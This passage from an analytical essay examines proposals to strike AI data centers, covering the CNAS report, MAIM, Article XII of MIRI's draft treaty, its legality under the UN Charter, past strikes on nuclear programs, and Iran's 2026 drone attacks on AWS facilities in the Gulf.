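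A state could also try to make the threat less urgent by preparing to withstand another country's lead in AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a RAND Corporation paper from April 2026, proposes relying on this kind of resilience. In the formula for the rival's loss, resilience lowers m. If m falls from 60% to 20% while d stays at 5%, the rival expects to lose 24%. With the same figures for war, a strike then makes sense only if the project has at least a 50% chance of success. Resilience does not lower d, so the strategy is useless to someone who puts d at 99% and believes no country can ride out the arrival of superintelligence.

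### The CNAS report and the headlines

In December 2025, a commentary in The Dispatch (2025) described a policy debate ranging from an AGI "Manhattan Project" to military preemption "to ensure no one can build such a capability." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people on a wide variety of tasks, a lower standard than superintelligence.

On August 27, 2026, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a study by Jacob Stokes, who had worked on national security in the Obama administration. The study supposes that AGI exists or is close, without taking a position on whether it will arrive, and examines how that would affect competition between the United States and China. It lists five ways AGI might change the balance of power, including large-scale loss of control, economic growth and new military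 capabilities.

The executive summary ends with nine recommendations and does not mention bombing. One recommendation is to hold a "scenario exercise" on when and how Washington might act to keep China from building AGI. Another is to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China builds it first. A third is to set up diplomatic channels on AI with allies and with China.

In the body of the report, Stokes wrote that a country that had fallen behind could sabotage the leading country's systems by infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He also wrote that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions", though this would cross a major threshold in relations between the United States and China. If China seemed about to reach AGI first after a surprise breakthrough, he thought Washington should consider military strikes,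 possibly before the system was finished. Officials would have to decide which buildings to hit and with what weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war.

Stokes discussed the study at an online event on September 3. The South China Morning Post reported that he wanted the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others to begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. This would help policymakers "work backwards from the science to the policy implications", as their predecessors had done with nuclear weapons. In the remarks the newspaper quoted, he did not call for an attack. He also hoped that the coming US-China talks on AI would be constructive.

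The newspaper's headline said that someone had urged the United States to consider strikes, which is accurate if one stresses "consider". Other outlets soon went further. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, kept "consider" in the headline but opened with the "brilliant idea" to "simply bomb their data centers to smithereens". He wrote that the report assumed AGI was inevitable, which it expressly does not. He also placed Stokes's remark from the event right after the sentence about bombing, which made Stokes seem to want officials to think through the details of a bombing. In the newspaper's account, the remark followed Stokes's point about intelligence.

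A week later WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), a German news report whose title means "crazy proposal", reported a proposal that the United States bomb China's AGI data centers. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor that uses AI to summarize the news. The monitor's entry, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), listed the report among possible hazards.

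CNAS proposed an exercise, so it is wrong to say that it "proposes military strikes". But Stokes wanted more than a discussion, since he thought strikes should be an option in some circumstances and wanted agencies to start on the groundwork. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, objected that striking data centers over how China might or might not use them in the future would be "the height of recklessness". He was criticizing a strike, however, and an exercise might well lead the participants to agree with him.

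The study finds that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because the country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, which it could not always do. The study also finds that AGI may emerge gradually, without anyone being able to observe when it arrives. If so, China's success would harm the United States less than supporters of a strike assume, and American officials might never get a clear signal that it was time to strike.

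### Stopping a rival and stopping everyone

The three proposals include similar attacks on similar buildings, but they have different purposes.

| | Yudkowsky, 2023 | MAIM, 2025 | CNAS, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Keep everyone from building superintelligence | Keep any one state from dominating the rest | Keep China from reaching AGI first |
| Trigger | A country outside the agreement builds a large cluster | A rival's project threatens dominance or loss of control | Evidence that China is close to AGI |
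| Who decides | The states enforcing the halt | Each state for itself | The US government |
| Who is bound | Every country, including the attackers | No one by agreement, but every leading state by fear | China |
| The attacker's own AI work | Stops | Continues within limits that rivals tolerate | Continues |

The last row matters most to anyone who is nearly certain of doom. Suppose a Chinese cluster has a 20% chance of producing a superintelligence that kills everyone, and the Americans or somebody else have an 80% chance of doing so anyway. Humanity's chance of survival is then 16%. If the Americans destroy the cluster and nothing else changes, that chance rises to 20%. But if the strike leads both countries to speed up their remaining projects, raising the risk from those projects from 80% to 85%, the chance of survival falls to 15%, even if no war follows. A strike to preserve an American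 lead could easily have that effect, since China would have strong reason to rebuild in secret. Yudkowsky's argument therefore does not support a country bombing its rival's data centers while it continues to train AI in its own.

Someone who thinks AI is safe in American hands and dangerous in Chinese ones will want to keep an American lead, which a halt would give up. But Chinese officials can just as sincerely believe the opposite, and then each side has the same excuse to attack the other. A halt that also binds the attackers avoids this problem, so using force to impose it is easier to defend to the people attacked.

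Even so, security specialists analyzed MAIM and tried to improve it, whereas many readers had dismissed Yudkowsky's airstrike clause as extremism. This is probably partly because MAIM was more familiar. Governments have planned for decades to sabotage rivals' weapons programs, and readers need no new belief about AI to see why a state would fear a stronger enemy. Yudkowsky first asked readers to accept that a commercial product would kill them all. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also wrote about keeping the peace, put physical attack near the end of a list and expected not to need it, while the TIME article had mentioned no milder steps. Schmidt's experience advising the American government on AI and defense may also have helped.

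These advantages mattered less in the general press, which called Stokes's idea crazy and reckless too. Wilkins mentioned Yudkowsky as an earlier thinker who had suggested bombing. The think tank's respectability did not reassure China either. The Chinese news site Guancha covered the proposal in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), whose title says that an American think tank had actually proposed attacking Chinese data centers. The article acknowledged that such a report is not American government policy, but said that openly discussing strikes still poisons the atmosphere. If the two governments are in a trust dilemma, this does real harm, because each will hold back only if it thinks the other is likely to.

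## The 2025 draft treaty that authorizes force

Yudkowsky's TIME article left open how large a cluster would have to be to provoke an attack, and what governments should try first. In September 2025 his Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried to settle such questions by publishing *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Article XII allows states to sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware.

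Before MIRI drafted its treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had proposed a worldwide moratorium on AI development, modeled partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. MIRI's drafters admitted that they were "not well-versed in international law" and expected governments and experts to rewrite their text. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team published a revised version in a paper.

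### The limits that force would protect

In the November version, the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and may use only training methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. Companies may keep running their existing models under supervision, a milder rule than the shutdown of all large clusters that Yudkowsky wanted in 2023.

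Within 120 days, members must move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into declared facilities that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so an owner could not do much forbidden training on an unmonitored cluster. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best of mid-2025, took about three times as much computation to train as the treaty would allow. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous, and because better training methods will get more out of the same computation.

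Countries that stay outside the treaty may not have any large AI clusters. Members would refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking machines. Members could use force only if a country got the hardware anyway.

### Article XII, step by step

Article XII begins with a claim of self-defense. It treats the development of superintelligence anywhere as a threat to every member, one that could grow so quickly that defending against it "may require pre-emptive actions". Most of these actions would be preventive rather than pre-emptive.

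A member may act on "credible evidence" that a state or private group, inside or outside the treaty, is pursuing superintelligence in violation of the limits, or "imminently intends" to. Under Article II, everyone must assume that unauthorized training above the limits aims at superintelligence, so an attacker needs evidence of a large training run but need not show that the run is dangerous. A thousand H100s could pass the ceiling in about twelve days and produce a model weaker than some that anyone could download in 2025. The presumption does not cover an undeclared cluster that has trained nothing, so an attacker would need some evidence of what the owner planned. Article XII therefore requires more evidence in this case than the TIME article, in which building the cluster was enough.

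Members should first try milder measures such as trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They may skip these in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", but this exception could cover most cases. A training run on a hundred thousand H100 chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, while sanctions take months or years to work. However, Scher and colleagues don't expect a model trained with that much compute to be dangerous with the methods of 2025. A run a thousand times larger would take the same chips about four months, which is long enough for serious diplomacy. The exception would be safer if it applied only to runs that large.

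The draft treaty permits cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips, military attacks on AI hardware, and physically disabling the facilities that support it. Every action must be necessary and proportionate. But the draft has no separate rule for countries with nuclear weapons, and it does not explicitly exclude a nuclear first strike. The omission is surprising, given how many people misread Yudkowsky on this point in 2023.

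The draft treaty requires attackers to limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The law of armed conflict is stricter, because it forbids an attack that would do excessive harm to civilians even if the mission requires it. The harm from attacking a data center is also hard to estimate. The Intercept (2026) reported that an outsider may be unable to tell whether a server holds a student's homework or Air Force research, and that even cloud providers may not know. Article V calls on members to keep AI chips apart from other computers, which would make the harm easier to estimate, but a country outside the treaty has no reason to separate them.

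The attackers may not use the action as a pretext to take territory, change a government or pursue wider military goals. They must publish a statement of the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping. They can delay the statement until "security permits", so the treaty does not guarantee the target a final warning. Yudkowsky is more careful in his North Korean example, which includes such a warning.

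The action must end once the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has stopped, once the chips are verifiably surrendered or destroyed, or once the attacker decides the threat is over. Other members promise not to retaliate or call the action aggression. Taken literally, this promise also binds a member whose data center has been bombed, and it is hard to imagine a major power keeping it.

### Who decides

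Between September and November, Article XII itself hardly changed, but the body that supervises it changed a great deal.

| | Website draft, September 2025 | Paper, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive council | 15 states, including the Security Council's five permanent members | The United States and China, with room to add others |
| Usual decision rule | Majority | Consensus |
| Needed to inspect a suspected site at short notice | A majority of the council | Consensus of the council |
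| Needed to attack it | One member's decision | One member's decision |
| Review after an attack | By the council, which reports to all members | By the council alone |

In both versions a single member can attack before the council has ruled. The treaty's dispute procedure requires an accused member to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough for members to wait for a ruling, but they concede that "no agreement can prevent a party from taking protective actions" it considers necessary for its security.

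Under the November version, China could veto an inspection of a Chinese data center but not an American airstrike on the same building. This is probably an accident of replacing majority votes with consensus, which Washington and Beijing would be more likely to accept. If the council also needs consensus to find, in its later review, that an American attack was unjustified, the United States could presumably block the finding, whereas a majority of the fifteen states could have outvoted it.

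These rules make the treaty easier to abuse, because a state could bomb a rival's industry and claim to have seen signs of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues answer that governments afraid for their survival will act whether or not a treaty allows it. Similar agreements usually leave such threats unstated, but Scher and colleagues wanted theirs in writing, partly because a clear threat deters better and partly because a written clause can include limits. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, presents the agreement as a way to avert war, since it gives frightened governments inspections and a complaints procedure to use before resorting to force.

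That is a fair defense of writing rules for force, but it is less convincing for these rules, because the promise not to retaliate or call an attack aggression makes it easier to attack on poor evidence. The treaty could require the council to approve any attack, give it a day or two to decide, and let a member act alone only if a dangerous run is about to finish.

### Whether a strike on a non-signatory would be legal

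Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force, and Article 51 allows self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Training an AI model is not an armed attack, so Article XII depends on reading self-defense to cover distant threats to a state's existence. According to Middle East Eye, the legal scholar Marko Milanovic said that most international lawyers consider that reading "legally untenable".

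Terry Gill, a retired professor of military law, agreed with that majority in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025). He would allow a state to strike first if it had persuasive evidence that an enemy could launch a serious attack in the foreseeable future and was taking concrete steps to do so, and if nothing else would stop the attack. He found no general right to bomb a country to keep it from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. Attacking a country that had an AI project but no hostile plans would be harder to justify than any case he discussed.

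Some lawyers are more permissive. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* defended Israel's 2025 attack, arguing that what counts as imminent can depend on context when weapons of mass destruction are involved. But it also relied on Israeli intelligence that Iran was planning to attack. A later Middle East Eye article explained that imminence normally requires clear evidence that the other state intends to strike and a short time in which to stop it. Fast AI development might satisfy the time requirement, but it is not evidence of intent. Near-certain doom makes intent even less plausible, since a government that understood the danger would be planning to destroy itself too.

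The treaty adds little to the case for using force against a country that never signed it. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, 1980), a treaty cannot bind an outside state without that state's consent, so a non-signatory cannot violate the limit on training. Members, by contrast, have agreed to Article XII in advance, though lawyers could dispute whether a state can validly consent to being bombed at another state's discretion.

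Under the draft, a state that withdraws can still be attacked if it later pursues superintelligence. It must also give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the sanctions on North Korea after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions, and they did not authorize anyone to bomb North Korea.

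Article XII could even endanger the rest of the agreement. Gill notes that lawyers widely regard the ban on force as a peremptory norm, a rule that states cannot set aside by treaty. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty that conflicts with such a norm is void, and its members cannot keep the other articles by removing the one that conflicts. A hostile government could argue that the chip inspections and training limits are therefore void too. A court would more likely interpret Article XII as permitting only what the Charter permits, but the drafters could remove the doubt by adding a sentence saying so.

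The milder measures are much easier to justify legally. States generally don't need a country's consent to refuse to sell it chips. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* concluded that most cyber sabotage of a rival's AI would probably not amount to a use of force, although it can break other rules of international law.

Other governments sometimes tolerate an illegal use of force. Gill's examples include the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962 and NATO's bombing during the Kosovo crisis of 1999. He thinks governments should do so only if a negotiated settlement was practically impossible and the attackers did no more than the emergency required. The limits in Article XII fit these conditions well, so a coalition might do better to admit that a strike was illegal and argue that it was excusable. That argument would work only if other governments also believed there was an emergency.

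### What Security Council authorization would change

Under *Chapter VII* of the United Nations Charter, the Security Council can authorize military action before any armed attack if it decides that a situation threatens the peace and considers other measures inadequate. Almost every country belongs to the United Nations and has agreed to carry out the Council's decisions, so authorization would also solve the problem that a treaty does not bind countries that have not joined it. In 2004 a UN panel urged the Council to consider early action against "urgent but non-imminent" threats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Addresses Global Security Issues*. The panel was thinking of dangers such as terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction, but the phrase also fits a rogue data center quite well.

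The Council could also act before anyone builds a forbidden cluster. In 2004 it required all states, whichever treaties they had signed, to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups. A similar resolution on AI training would give non-signatories a legal duty they now lack, and they would know the limits in advance.

A Security Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto, so even if the United States and China agreed, Russia, Britain and France would each have to support it or abstain. Authorization would not improve the intelligence or stop the target from retaliating. An appeal to the Council is only one of the measures that Article XII lists to try before force, and the draft does not specify what a member should do if the Council refuses. An attack after a refusal would be much harder to excuse than one the Council had never considered.

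### Whether enforcement needs a surveillance state

Haldar raised this objection in *AI doomers will doom us*, in response to Yudkowsky's interviews. He argued that enforcing a moratorium would require "an all-seeing police state". Since people might train AI on ordinary processors as well as AI chips, the authorities would have to monitor all computing, end encryption, and watch chip factories and household electricity use. He expected them to suppress other technologies next.

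The draft is much narrower. Its rule would affect hardly anyone at home, because very few individuals own more than 16 H100-equivalents. But Scher and colleagues accept that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued for five years, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only about 4 × 10²¹, and an unmonitored cluster could train it in three days. They doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be morally wrong to try. They would instead restrict research that makes training more efficient.

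This shifts the surveillance from computers to scientists. Officials could interview people who used to work on restricted topics, track where they work now and place auditors in some organizations. The September draft would also have tracked researchers' whereabouts. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. They would lose a good deal of freedom, because the treaty forbids teaching or publishing prohibited work. A footnote suggests that governments explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

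Haldar's description therefore does not fit the treaty's early years, but it could fit later ones. If the restrictions slowed efficiency gains to 20% a year, the computation needed would still fall about 240-fold over a thirty-year halt, roughly as much as it would in five years at the present rate. Governments would then have to monitor much smaller computers or accept that the halt was failing.

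Scher and colleagues mainly answer that the alternative is worse. Without a treaty, they expect a private company to build superintelligence and perhaps one to ten people to control it, with few ways to stop them from making their power permanent. They note that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict some research, and they suggest shared control, narrow powers and transparency as safeguards. The comparison should matter to anyone who expects superintelligence soon, even if they think it would obey its owners. It is less persuasive to someone who thinks ordinary regulation could prevent that concentration of power. Shared control is also less reassuring when one of the two governments in charge is a one-party state that already monitors its citizens closely.

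### From near-certainty to a 10% risk

The book's website bases its case for force on the near-certainty that superintelligence would kill everyone. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* argues that any government that understood the danger would want a treaty, because building superintelligence is suicide. It allows that a reckless state might proceed if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, but says that state would be mistaken about the odds. It adds that if a country pressed on anyway, treaty members might have to use military force, even at the risk of war, because "saving the human race ought to qualify" as a good enough cause.

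Two months later, Scher and colleagues argued from a 10% risk instead, which lets them appeal to governments that don't accept the book's conclusion. They note that 38% of respondents to a 2023 survey of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. However, the treaty's preamble still contains the stronger claim, expressing alarm that superintelligence "would lead to the deaths of all people".

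A 10% risk is a reasonable basis for a halt, which governments can lift if the danger turns out to be small. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the precautionary principle, which favors protective measures before the science is settled, already gives states grounds to restrict AI and a duty to cooperate. The principle gives much less support to bombing, since a war could also be catastrophic. The comparison with nuclear safety rules doesn't support bombing either, because governments do not bomb their neighbors' nuclear plants for being badly run.

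The lower figure also changes why a country might refuse to halt. A country that goes ahead despite a 99% risk has made a terrible mistake, whereas one facing a 10% risk may agree with the coalition about the odds and decide to gamble. The gamble would still be wrong because it endangers everyone else, but the coalition could not expect to prevent it by providing better information. On the earlier break-even figures, someone who puts the risk at 10% could not support a strike on Russia, and could support one on North Korea only if the cluster had at least an 8% chance of producing superintelligence.

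Supporters of the clause can reply that it is meant to deter. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a strong nuclear power will build a large cluster, a 50% chance that the cluster will then produce superintelligence, and a 10% chance that the superintelligence will kill everyone. The expected loss is 2.5% of humanity. Suppose a strike would end the project but, on the earlier figures for a war with Russia, kill an expected 12% of humanity. If the coalition always carried out its threat, the threat would reduce expected deaths if it lowered the chance that anyone builds the cluster from 50% to below about 21%.

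If the country builds the cluster anyway, a coalition that put the risk at 10% would expect to lose 12% of humanity by striking and only 5% by leaving the cluster alone. It would have good reason to back down, and the other side could work this out beforehand. At 99%, the coalition would expect to lose almost 50% by leaving the cluster alone, so it would have good reason to strike. Near-certainty therefore makes the threat believable as well as the strike worthwhile. At 10%, the coalition would probably be bluffing if it threatened Russia, though it could be serious about the same threat against North Korea. It could reserve the military clause for cases where a wider war was unlikely and rely on embargoes and sabotage elsewhere, but neither version of the treaty makes that distinction.

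## What past strikes show about stopping a program by bombing

Most of the calculations so far assume that destroying a data center ends the project inside it. If bombing only delays the project, a coalition runs the same risk of war for a smaller benefit, and may have to run that risk again a few years later. No state has bombed a data center to stop an AI program, so the closest evidence comes from the few attacks on nuclear programs. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer wrote that there had arguably been three attacks aimed narrowly at a nuclear program: sabotage of a heavy water plant in occupied Norway during the Second World War, and Israeli airstrikes on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Israel and the United States have since attacked Iran.

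### Iraq, 1981

Israel destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. The Israeli government said Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. But the reactor was poorly suited to that, international inspectors were monitoring it, and France would probably have cut off the fuel if Iraq had cheated. According to Braut-Hegghammer, Iraq wanted Osirak for the know-how it would need if it later got a better, uninspected reactor. So Israel had reason to worry about Iraq's intentions, but the reactor was not about to produce a bomb.

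Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack prompted Iraq to start a secret weapons program and forced it to take a harder, slower technical route. The program was grossly inefficient, but within ten years Iraq was on the threshold of being able to make a nuclear weapon. Then Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait, lost the war of 1991, and had to admit UN inspectors, who found and dismantled a much larger program than the coalition had known about when it bombed Iraq.

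Iraq might have had a bomb by 1991 if it had kept the reactor, as defenders of the strike can argue. But the time Israel gained was useful only because a war that Iraq started for unrelated reasons stopped the program before that time ran out. In the meantime, Iraq had moved the program out of sight, and Braut-Hegghammer warns that such attacks can give the outside world a false sense of security. Osirak is a precedent for striking a country that has not consented to the rules, as Yudkowsky said, but it is a poor example of a strike that solved the problem.

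### Syria, 2007

In September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar in the Syrian desert. American officials later said it was a nearly finished plutonium reactor that Syria had built with North Korean help. Syria denied this and cleared the site. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor.

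The strike on Syria's reactor is the strongest example in favor of bombing. Syria did not retaliate, and nobody has produced evidence that it rebuilt the reactor. Syria had depended on a foreign supplier, so it could not easily start again, and a civil war broke out there in 2011. The strike may also have kept the Islamic State group, which later held the area, from capturing the reactor.

Israel did not publicly admit the attack for more than ten years, and its silence probably made it easier for the Syrian government to do nothing. A coalition enforcing a halt could not stay silent, because it would have to announce its threat in advance to deter anyone, and the draft treaty of 2025 requires attackers to state publicly what they did and why. A government attacked publicly is under more pressure to respond.

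### Iran since June 2025

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for twelve days in June 2025. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants at the center of the program, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). President Trump said they had "obliterated" the program. Eight months later, on February 28, 2026, the United States went to war with Iran again, and Trump cited Iran's nuclear program as one of the main reasons.

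The damage has lasted. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council in October 2026 that his agency had seen no attempt to repair any of the facilities hit in either year (Associated Press, *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes*, 2026). Sixteen months without visible reconstruction is a real delay. Braut-Hegghammer thought in 2011 that an attack on Iran could speed up its path to a weapon, but there is no public evidence that the strikes have done so.

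But Grossi could speak only about the damaged sites. Before the attack, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. By the IAEA's standard measure, that is enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The agency has been unable to check the stockpile since the attack, and in June 2026 it had no information about it, according to the Associated Press's *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026).

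Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that morning. In November 2026, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites, and the United States, Britain, France and Germany have accused it of "stonewalling", as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

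The attackers therefore damaged the program but lost knowledge of it. That may have been worthwhile if the hidden part is small, but very bad if Iran is enriching uranium at an undiscovered site. Governments can't currently tell which is true. Attacking a data center whose host had admitted inspectors would lead to the same loss of knowledge, since the host would almost certainly expel them.

### Which programs a strike can stop

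Braut-Hegghammer thinks the effect of a strike depends largely on how advanced the program is. A state with little nuclear infrastructure may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, or find that nobody will sell it the equipment again. A state halfway to making its own nuclear fuel could go either way, because rebuilding costs more but the attack gives it a stronger reason to want a deterrent. A state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild fastest, and an attack may persuade undecided leaders to build a bomb.

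Syria had an early program, Iraq had one at a middle stage, and Iran had the most advanced, though the outcome there is still uncertain. With so few cases, the pattern could be a coincidence, but the explanation is plausible and also applies to AI. A country that has stolen its chips and copied other people's training methods resembles Syria, while one with its own chip industry and thousands of good researchers is at the advanced end of the scale. A strike is therefore most likely to work against the holdouts least likely to build superintelligence.

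Braut-Hegghammer also argues that a strike is likely to backfire in the long run unless the attackers then address the target's security fears. States enforcing an AI halt could offer the target a guarantee against further attack and access to the benefits of supervised AI in return for inspections. The target would find such an offer easier to accept before the bombing than after it.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers

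The war of 2026 also included probably the first deliberate airstrikes on data centers, according to *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). Before dawn on March 1, Iranian drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other organizations. In Bahrain, a strike near a third AWS site damaged it.

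AWS divides each of its regions into separate zones so customers can keep working if one fails. *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the attacks took down two of the three zones in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Several large banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing app reported disruptions. In April, a second zone in Bahrain failed, which took the whole region offline.

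On September 15, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. It was still working on the other two zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, as Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*. But most customers had resumed operating in other regions long before then, by restoring backups or copying the data they could still reach.

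Kahn reported that, according to Iran's Fars News Agency, the attack in Bahrain was meant to find out how such centers help the enemy's military and intelligence services. The American military uses AWS, including to run Anthropic's model Claude. However, an analysis republished by Georgia Tech noted that the Pentagon normally requires its data to stay in the United States or on its own bases, and that it was unclear whether Iran had meant to hit the Bahrain site. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defense think tank, considered it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether these buildings did military work. It suggested that Iran more plausibly wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf, disrupt daily life there and warn companies that help the American military.

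On March 11, a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit an Iranian state bank's data center in Tehran. At the end of the month, Iran threatened a long list of American technology companies, and on April 2 its state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data center in Dubai.

None of this slowed the industry's growth much. AWS had record sales in the second quarter, and Amazon planned to invest $220 billion in 2026, mostly in new infrastructure (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The Emirates responded by considering underground data centers (Tom's Hardware, *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*). Iraq also responded to the strike on Osirak by hiding its nuclear program, though the Emirates would be protecting an ordinary business.

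### Why a cloud outage is a poor guide to a halted training run

If developers keep a copy of a half-trained model in another building, a strike on the data center would delay them mainly by the time they need to find enough other chips. They already save copies every so often because chips fail all the time in large clusters. They can resume from the last copy, so they would lose little of the work already done. A training run has no customers, so its damage can't be measured in hours of lost service, as a cloud company measures it when a bank's servers fail and the bank's customers notice within minutes.

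Strikes could set a program back much less or much more than the Gulf outages suggest. AWS has not restored its Bahrain region in more than six months, but it had little reason to hurry back into a war zone its customers had left. A government that thought superintelligence would make it dominant would hurry to rebuild. On the other hand, AWS's customers could move to spare computers on other continents. A holdout under a chip embargo could not, and a large training run is harder to move than a bank's website because it needs thousands of closely connected chips.

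Iran also had a different aim. It was probably trying to inflict harm, and a few days of chaos could achieve that. A coalition enforcing a halt would have to keep one project from finishing for years. None of the reported disruption in the Gulf involved a frontier training run. Still, the strikes showed that cheap drones can put a data center out of action for half a year or more. They also destroyed data permanently, but only where the owner had no copy elsewhere.

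### What bombing leaves behind

In Iran, the bombs wrecked the large fixed plants, but nobody can now account for the uranium, which trucks can carry. A larger share of an AI program is portable than of a nuclear program like Iran's.

The finished model is the most portable part of an AI program. Amazon's Ergo, one of the largest models that anyone can download, has about 1.1 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At one or two bytes each, they fit on a single drive. Unlike uranium, a model can be copied, and a developer can put copies in a dozen countries in a day. Running the model also takes chips, but far fewer than training it. A strike therefore has to come before training ends, because afterwards it would destroy the site where the model was trained but not the model itself.

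A host that expects an attack can also move its chips, spread them over several sites or put them underground. Spreading them out makes training slower and harder because the chips constantly exchange data, but a government might accept that to protect them.

The case for force is stronger for AI than for nuclear programs in one respect, because AI chips are harder to replace than centrifuges. Iran learned to build its own centrifuges, but only a few companies in the world can manufacture advanced AI chips. If an embargo holds, a country that loses its chips cannot replace them for years. If the country can evade the embargo, it buys more chips and the coalition has gained only a few months. So even when a coalition bombs, the length of the delay depends in large part on the embargo.

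The know-how is already widespread. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, took to match the best models that companies sold. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship open-weight models had been about two to six months behind when they came out. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used a different measure and put the lag at around four months. The companies may have had stronger unreleased models, so the true gap could be larger.

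Without a halt, destroying the leading company's project would delay AI development only by the few months its competitors need to catch up. If governments do agree on a halt, everyone will still have models that are only months behind the most advanced ones at the time. A holdout could build on those models, which airstrikes cannot remove from circulation.

### How quickly the targets shrink

The computing power needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast. They used results from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. They then looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models, within each of which Meta had used the same methods at several sizes, to see how much ability extra computing power buys. On average, ability rose by 0.168 points each time the natural logarithm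 of the computing power rose by one. Frontier models had been gaining a further 0.297 points a year that computing power did not explain. The yearly saving from better methods is then

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

so each year developers need about a sixth of the computing power they needed the year before. The uncertainty is enormous: across the three generations, the estimates ran from no saving at all to fiftyfold. Scher and colleagues assumed a threefold saving in their treaty paper.

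Frontier models also need less computing power than outsiders had believed. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 25,000 H100 chips three months. The table shows how long it would take before fewer chips could train an equally capable model in three months. The draft treaty lets anyone keep up to sixteen chips unmonitored.

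| Yearly saving from better methods | 1,000 chips are enough after | 100 chips after | 16 chips after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold (Ho and colleagues) | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
| Threefold (Scher and colleagues) | 3 years | 5 years | 7 years |
| 20% (if a halt restricts research) | 18 years | 30 years | 40 years |

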